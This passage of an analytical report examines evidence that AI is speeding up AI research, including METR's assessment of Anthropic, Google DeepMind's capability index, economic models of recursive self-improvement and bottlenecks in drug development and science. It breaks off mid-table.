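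METR's figure also measures a slightly different speedup from the one Anthropic had been assessing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace in an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. If AI sped up research by 15% in that earlier period and has since sped it up by a further 80%, research would now be slightly more than twice as fast as without AI.

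Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

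METR also reviewed the August report itself and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

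### What outsiders can't check

In exchange for access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and disclose which findings depended on that material. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR (Zvi).

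Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, since competitors would want to copy a proven method for speeding up AI research. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from testing the most important part of METR's conclusion, its explanation of what caused the acceleration.

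The published material roughly shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and readers can compare that with the scores of its public models. But readers can't judge whether a particular advance came from AI or from people, or whether METR missed another explanation. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what it meant as a whole. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which forecasters would need to judge whether progress could speed up further.

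Zvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it. A better reason to take METR's judgment seriously is that the project's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

### Google DeepMind's steadier numbers

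In its October 2026 report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind said its internal capability index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

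The units of Google's index can't be compared with AECI points, but the ratios between new and old rates can be. Google's is 0.118 / 0.091, or about 1.3:

| Measurement | New pace divided by old pace |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment on Anthropic | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
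| Google DeepMind's index since April 2026 | 1.3 (not significant) |

Google's result is therefore closer to METR's than the phrase "no significant speed-up" suggests. A 30% rise would be a considerable acceleration if real, and it is close to METR's figure for all developers together. Google had only about six months of data after April, which is probably too little to distinguish a 30% rise from noise.

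A doubling of the pace would have been easier to see. Ho and colleagues' simulations suggest that researchers can detect a doubling in such an index within two or three months. So Google's pace probably did not double in April, unless its index is much noisier than the simulated one.

METR and Google also divided their data at different dates. METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period before it, while Google compared the months since April 2026 with those before April. If Google had already sped up in late 2025, some of its faster months would count towards the old rate, so it might have found a larger increase using METR's dates.

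Anthropic may still have gained more from AI than its competitors have. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas Google named compute as one reason for Argon's high score. OpenAI measured only a small increase in its own pace, Mother Jones reported. But differences in method could account for much of the gap, and nobody has yet applied the same method, with the same access, to two of these companies.

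Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim and the October report's can both be true if AI, which the report showed was already writing most of the code, was helping a lot without yet raising the measured rate of progress. Progress could also have sped up after the report. But his remark is weak evidence of that because it doesn't include a measurement. Faster releases don't settle the matter either, because each new model may improve by less.

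### Why staff estimates mislead

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

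METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers (Infobae). In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Even an accurate answer about one person's work doesn't directly measure the company's progress. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time, or about 54%, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The person can still truthfully say that AI makes them 12 times as fast at the tasks they use it for. People also use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, so a large increase in output can bring a much smaller increase in value.

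People can be wrong about their own speed too. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source software projects they already knew well. Anyone can read and improve the code of such projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, because people otherwise tend to choose AI for the tasks where they expect it to help. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the trial and a larger replication.

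Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI. They had therefore needed almost 50% more time than they thought. They may have misjudged this because waiting for an AI system and correcting its work feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer.

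The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is not evidence that AI slows programmers down now. In METR's follow-up, which used newer tools, developers who returned from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the follow-up did not firmly establish a speed-up.

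By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. This reluctance makes the experiment hard to repeat when its result matters most. A company that depends on AI for most of its code is unlikely to ban it from half its projects for a few months to measure the effect.

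### From lines of code to research

Code is a convenient measure of productivity because companies can count it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the count ignores quality. As recently as late 2025, Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' (The Decoder).

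Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that such a large increase is still informative. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding tools alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

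A simple model shows how eightfold code can imply a much smaller gain in research. Suppose research needs both code and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. In this model, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, it is best to keep the same division of time even when coding gets faster. Other work therefore stays constant, and eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^s. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, that is the cube root of 8, or 2.

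The table shows the result for other shares. The first column assumes half of the new code is padding, so the real increase is only fourfold. The last column uses a newer figure from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, which put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

| Share of time spent coding | 4 times the code | 8 times the code | 45 times the code |
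| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fifth | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| One third | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| One half | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.7 |

The result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption that researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. Suppose AI makes coding only four times as fast, but researchers then spend two-thirds of their time on it instead of one-third. They again produce eight times as much code. In a standard model that allows this much shifting between the two kinds of work, research output still doubles.

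Whether the new code is as valuable as the old matters more, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified. This problem doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's figure, which counts only accepted code, but accepted code can still be longer than necessary. The figure also covers contributors across the company, so we can learn little from it about researchers if product engineers account for most of the increase.

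The newest figure makes the assumption even less plausible. If a line of code were worth as much as before, the middle row of the table would imply that the productivity of Anthropic's researchers rose from 2 to 3.6 times its old level in a single quarter. The two figures have slightly different baselines, but the difference is too small to explain the jump. It seems more likely that code has become so easy to write that people now produce a lot of it for small purposes. Kwa's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the idea that an eightfold increase in code could mean almost nothing, but it doesn't establish that productivity has doubled.

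Making researchers more productive also speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor because, as Todd points out, progress needs compute as well as labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if all of Anthropic's technical staff worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He doubted that Mythos Preview had sped up staff that much, and guessed that the real gain in labour was about 1.55 times.

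If the relation between labour and progress has the same form throughout, doubling researchers' productivity would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and Greenblatt's figure of a 1.55-fold increase in productivity would make it about 1.2 times as fast. METR's conclusion requires a much larger gain in productivity. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied that pace by about 1.8. By Greenblatt's estimate, staff would have to work slightly more than four times as fast to achieve this.

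So either AI became much more helpful between Mythos Preview and October, or METR's estimate is too high, or progress depends more on labour than Greenblatt thought. Anthropic had several stronger models by October, which makes the first explanation plausible. The redacted evidence might help decide between the three.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year (Zvi).

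The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which would inflate the figure if they overrated Claude's part in projects. It also measures AI's share of the work, which could exceed its share of the progress if AI leads many routine projects while people make the few decisions that matter most. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

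## What decides whether self-improvement runs away, levels off or stalls?

If AI takes over most of AI research, progress could keep getting faster, settle at a new steady rate, or speed up for a while and then slow down. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economic models of research show why this isn't certain. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

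### The feedback model

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given level of ability. (According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) R is the research effort that goes into improving the software. In the model,

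growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the time scale. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. Doubling the growth rate takes twice the effort if λ is 1, but four times the effort if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is four times as good.

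A team of fixed size therefore slows down over time, and a company that wants steady progress has to keep hiring. AI could change this. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, and A can replace R in the formula:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The outcome now depends on whether λ or β is larger. Economists usually compare them using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant and the software improves exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling.

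Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.71. With the two values swapped, it is 1.41. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

| Doubling | r = 2 (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | r = 1 | r = 0.5 (λ = 0.5, β = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
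| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, or 3.4 times the length of the first. This means that nothing in the model stops the acceleration, not that software would literally become infinitely good. Whatever stops it must come from outside the model, such as a physical limit or a shortage of chips. When r is 0.5, progress never stops, but it slows so much that most people alive at the start would not see the tenth doubling.

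The value of r determines the long-run direction but has little effect on the size of the first jump. Suppose software has been doubling every 12 months and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If β is 1, growth then slows as the software improves, returning to the old rate once the software is ten times as good. That tenfold improvement takes about two years, compared with more than three at the old pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is therefore compatible with any value of r, and the speedup could be the start of a runaway process or could fade.

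### Estimating r from past research

If research effort and a technology both grow at steady rates for a long time, r equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to US productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Over that period, research effort grew nearly thirtyfold and productivity only about 2.5-fold.

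The data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, who found the same pattern in individual industries, including semiconductors. Moore's law held its steady pace because the industry kept increasing its research effort. With constant effort, chips would have improved more and more slowly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress doesn't have to slow when research productivity falls, because more people working in parallel and sharing better methods can make up for it. A self-improving AI would have to supply the extra research effort itself, whereas in the chip industry it came from outside the loop.

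If r were 0.27 for AI software, self-improvement would fizzle out quickly. The estimates for software are higher:

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, programs for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

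(The Stockfish range is a rough calculation from the standard error that Erdil and colleagues report.)

Only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1. For every field except Stockfish, the estimate depends on a single average rate of improvement and a count of people who published papers on the subject. Stockfish has much better data, with hundreds of measurements of its strength and a daily record of the tests its developers ran. Its results also show that dividing one growth rate by another, as a shortcut, can mislead badly. For Stockfish the shortcut gives 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate, which is below 1.

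Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the US productivity data can support the model. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. The data didn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, had no effect on productivity. People who already believe that research drives productivity can use the estimate of r, but the data alone give little reason to hold that belief.

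*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models using two measures of research effort. When effort is measured by the number of published papers, the whole 90% range for r is above 1. The other estimate uses figures from OpenAI, where staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

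Both measures leave out useful research done elsewhere. Language models, for example, use a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision. If academic research grows more slowly than research inside AI companies, including it would lower the measured growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r.

Agreement between papers on this subject is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them rely on the same estimates. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and an earlier one arguing that such an explosion is plausible both draw heavily on the same estimates from 2024.

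### Substitutes and complements

So far, this section has treated research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. A company that automates research gets a lot more labour but not necessarily more chips.

Whether this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as a bakery can use electric ovens in place of gas ones. They are complements if neither is much use without the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, because once the ovens are full, hiring more bakers doesn't produce more bread. AI researchers could substitute for compute by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, but at some point they might just be waiting for results.

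A standard formula covers the whole range. If labour and compute both start at 1 and count equally,

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is 1 for perfect substitutes and negative for complements. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and compute doesn't:

| Relation between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
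| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 5.5 | 500 | no limit |
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| Weak complements (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

In the Cobb–Douglas case there is no ceiling, but labour alone has a weaker effect, which lowers r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Labour then accounts for one-third, so r falls to a third of its old value if compute stays fixed. All their estimates of r for AI then drop below 1, with computer vision, for example, going from 1.44 to 0.48.

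If compute and research labour are complements, the acceleration must end at some point, however large r is, but progress could become much faster before then. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

Current data can hardly distinguish these cases, for much the same reason that early data can't locate the top of an S-curve. With ten times the labour, weak complements give 2.8 and Cobb–Douglas gives 3.2, and the gap becomes obvious only with far more labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the relation using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings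 as inconclusive.

Whether compute limits self-improvement depends largely on how compute is measured. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which is evidence against the two being strong complements. But the largest models have grown too. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model, a company with ten times the chips may not be able to run more of them than before, and the supply of experiments has grown much less than the supply of chips.

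### More chips, more data and more time

The calculations with fixed compute are too pessimistic about self-improvement if companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and this second feedback loop could sustain self-improvement as long as investors keep investing. But it is slower, because new chips need data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that very large data centres take one to three years to build, and cites Meta's Hyperion, which has a lead time of four to five years.

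*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that, over a decade, the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped them. It expects better algorithms to multiply the effect by 1,000 over the same period. Together, these gains amount to fivefold growth a year, compared with at least tenfold at the time. Although the paper predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, it expects this growth to slow unless something new, such as automated research, speeds it up. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no visible bottleneck for the next 12 months, so no such limit seems close.

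Progress in algorithms may also depend on how many chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If many discoveries help only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of discoveries they could use. Another explanation is that companies knew they would have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. With a fixed supply, they might have found different algorithms.

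Data could run short too. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Part of this came from filtering poor text out of the training material, a gain that companies can't repeat many times. If he is right, past rates of improvement overstate what automated researchers could achieve by finding better algorithms. However, an earlier study found that most new algorithms have the same effect as more data, which would make a shortage less serious. AI might also help produce data for later stages of training, such as practice problems with checkable answers.

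Time is harder to substitute for. With an r of 2, the tenth doubling in the earlier table takes 16 days, but an experiment that needs a month of training still takes a month. Some discoveries also have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill object that the standard model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough AI researchers it allows practically infinite progress in five minutes.

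Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one. A million AI researchers are therefore useful only if they can divide up the work and combine the results. If their ability to do this improves as fast as their numbers grow, the standard result still holds. If it improves much more slowly, automation could raise the rate of progress without making it rise indefinitely.

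### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, which makes r about 1. They infer from the relation between training compute and ECI scores that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

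The best available figure for the actual gain comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025. Claude models gained 16 ECI points after that, so each point raised output by about 9%. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by only about 1.9. Without more people and chips, progress would slow. The true gain is probably even smaller, because the staff figure is likely too high.

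But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point would have been about 19%, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In one of the newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort may also be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation can't yet show which side of the threshold AI is on, and is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

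Companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track this spending, along with headcount and how researchers use their time. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such experiments would directly test how far labour can replace compute, but running them at the scale of the largest models would be extremely expensive.

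Even if AI passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. The first tenfold improvement in that process makes training about 1.8 times as efficient as it was originally, but a second tenfold improvement raises this only to 1.98 times. The acceleration would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

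In a July note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is compatible with their rough estimate that AI is below the threshold, since they also think the feedback is getting stronger.

### What forecasters expect

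In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on how much automated research would speed up AI. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines the growth of training compute with improvements in algorithms. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after pretraining.

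The participants then had to suppose that AI was already better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely rose, to 20.5%. Most participants therefore thought AI could be very good at research without tripling the pace of progress. The experts considered a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters, however, remained much more sceptical.

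With only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different. The question also covers any threefold acceleration, including one that later fades, so we can't infer from the answers what the participants thought about r. They answered more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and some might now give a higher probability.

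## Does faster AI make the rest of the world change faster?

Chips and training runs limit how fast AI research can go, and most other work has limits of its own. A farmer has to wait a season for a crop, and a doctor may have to wait a year to learn whether a treatment works. How much AI can speed up such work depends mainly on the steps it leaves unchanged.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If AI makes a share p of a process s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

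1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The unchanged steps still take 1 − p of the original time, and the faster ones now take p/s. If s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). So if AI can speed up half of a process, the whole can become at most twice as fast, and if it can speed up 90%, at most ten times:

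| Share that AI speeds up | AI is 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making 90% of the work twice as fast saves the same amount of time as making half of it ten times as fast. Once AI is very fast at its share of the work, making it faster adds little, and further gains have to come from having it do more of the steps.

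Suppose a new drug needs 4.5 years of laboratory work and then the usual 10.5 years from first human trial to approval, for a total of 15. The laboratory share, p, is 0.3. If AI did all the laboratory work overnight, the drug would still take 10.5 years to arrive, only 1.4 times as fast. A company called Mithril Medicine is already in a similar position. Its founder and only employee used Claude to organise work with 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Trials in people can't begin before the end of 2028.

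Companies spend part of the 10.5 years finding patients and writing documents rather than waiting, and AI can help with both. Inc. Russia reports that at Enveda, a drug developer, Claude took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would have taken about three months by hand. The example comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could ease recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients. If treatment and follow-up take six of the 15 years, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, developing the drug would take 6.9 years, about 2.2 times as fast as before.

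Better drugs could shorten trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of that benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year. Companies ran stages in parallel, infections were common, and the vaccines worked so well that the difference showed within months. Few diseases offer such good conditions for a trial, but the example shows that the process doesn't have to take ten years.

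The formula also measures only how long one drug takes, so it misses changes in how many arrive each year. Historically, about one in ten drugs that entered human trials gained approval. If AI found candidates good enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, even if no trial got shorter.

### A century in a decade, or decades of adoption

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of progress in a decade, and Dario Amodei's forecast for biology and medicine is similar. In an October 2024 essay, he expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of between 5 and 20 times. By the formula, even infinitely fast AI would have to speed up at least 80% of the process to make it 5 times faster, and at least 95% to make it 20 times faster.

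Amodei later said that he did not expect this effect within two years but that it might come in a decade, according to *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*, Asharq Al-Awsat's report on an Anthropic event in June 2026.

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted, which they call diffusion. They argue that diffusion can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

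They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will want long trials of the next tool, however well it scores on a benchmark.

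The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Forethought's paper also predicts that institutions will lag. In its imagined history, where the years from 1925 run ten times as fast, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both sides would also accept that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed list of steps, and that the largest gains come from removing or replacing steps, as email did when it let people send messages without a postman.

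Forecasters disagree about how quickly people can redesign a process around a new technology. Factory owners took decades to adapt to electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow that pattern. Those who expect compressed progress think AI will do much of the redesigning itself, which electric motors could not do.

If AI did most of the thinking in a field for several years and finished results still arrived at the old pace, that would be evidence against the compressed-progress view. Medicine and energy are better tests than mathematics, which everyone expects to speed up. The forecast would have failed if AI research effort had matched that of all human researchers for five years and companies were still not bringing noticeably more treatments or cheaper power to market.

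Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if AI spread quickly in places where mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict. For example, most hospitals might let AI make diagnoses alone within a few years of the first hospital doing so, or a rich country's economy might grow by more than 5% a year for several years. Many people trying a chatbot is much weaker evidence, since someone can use one every week without changing how they work.

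### Faster research, slower experiments

Some effects of AI are already visible in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, records of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The surveyed researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 means working about 1.2 times as fast. But the researchers estimated these savings themselves, and the programmers in METR's trial were badly wrong when they did the same.

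About 41% of the researchers said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15 but the laboratory can still test only ten, the backlog grows by five a month, and the laboratory makes more discoveries only if it can pick the best ten of the 15. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said that tasks AI may not yet be good at still constrain discovery (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

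Picking the best ideas is hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI system's hypothesis without a good reason to expect a result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for governments and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

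This problem mostly disappears where results are easy to check. Software such as Lean can verify a mathematical argument automatically, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first for this reason. The series of mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 is consistent with that prediction.

A study of what scientists actually do with AI found the same divide. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is based on about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the detailed figures. These are for Claude's general interface:

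| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% |
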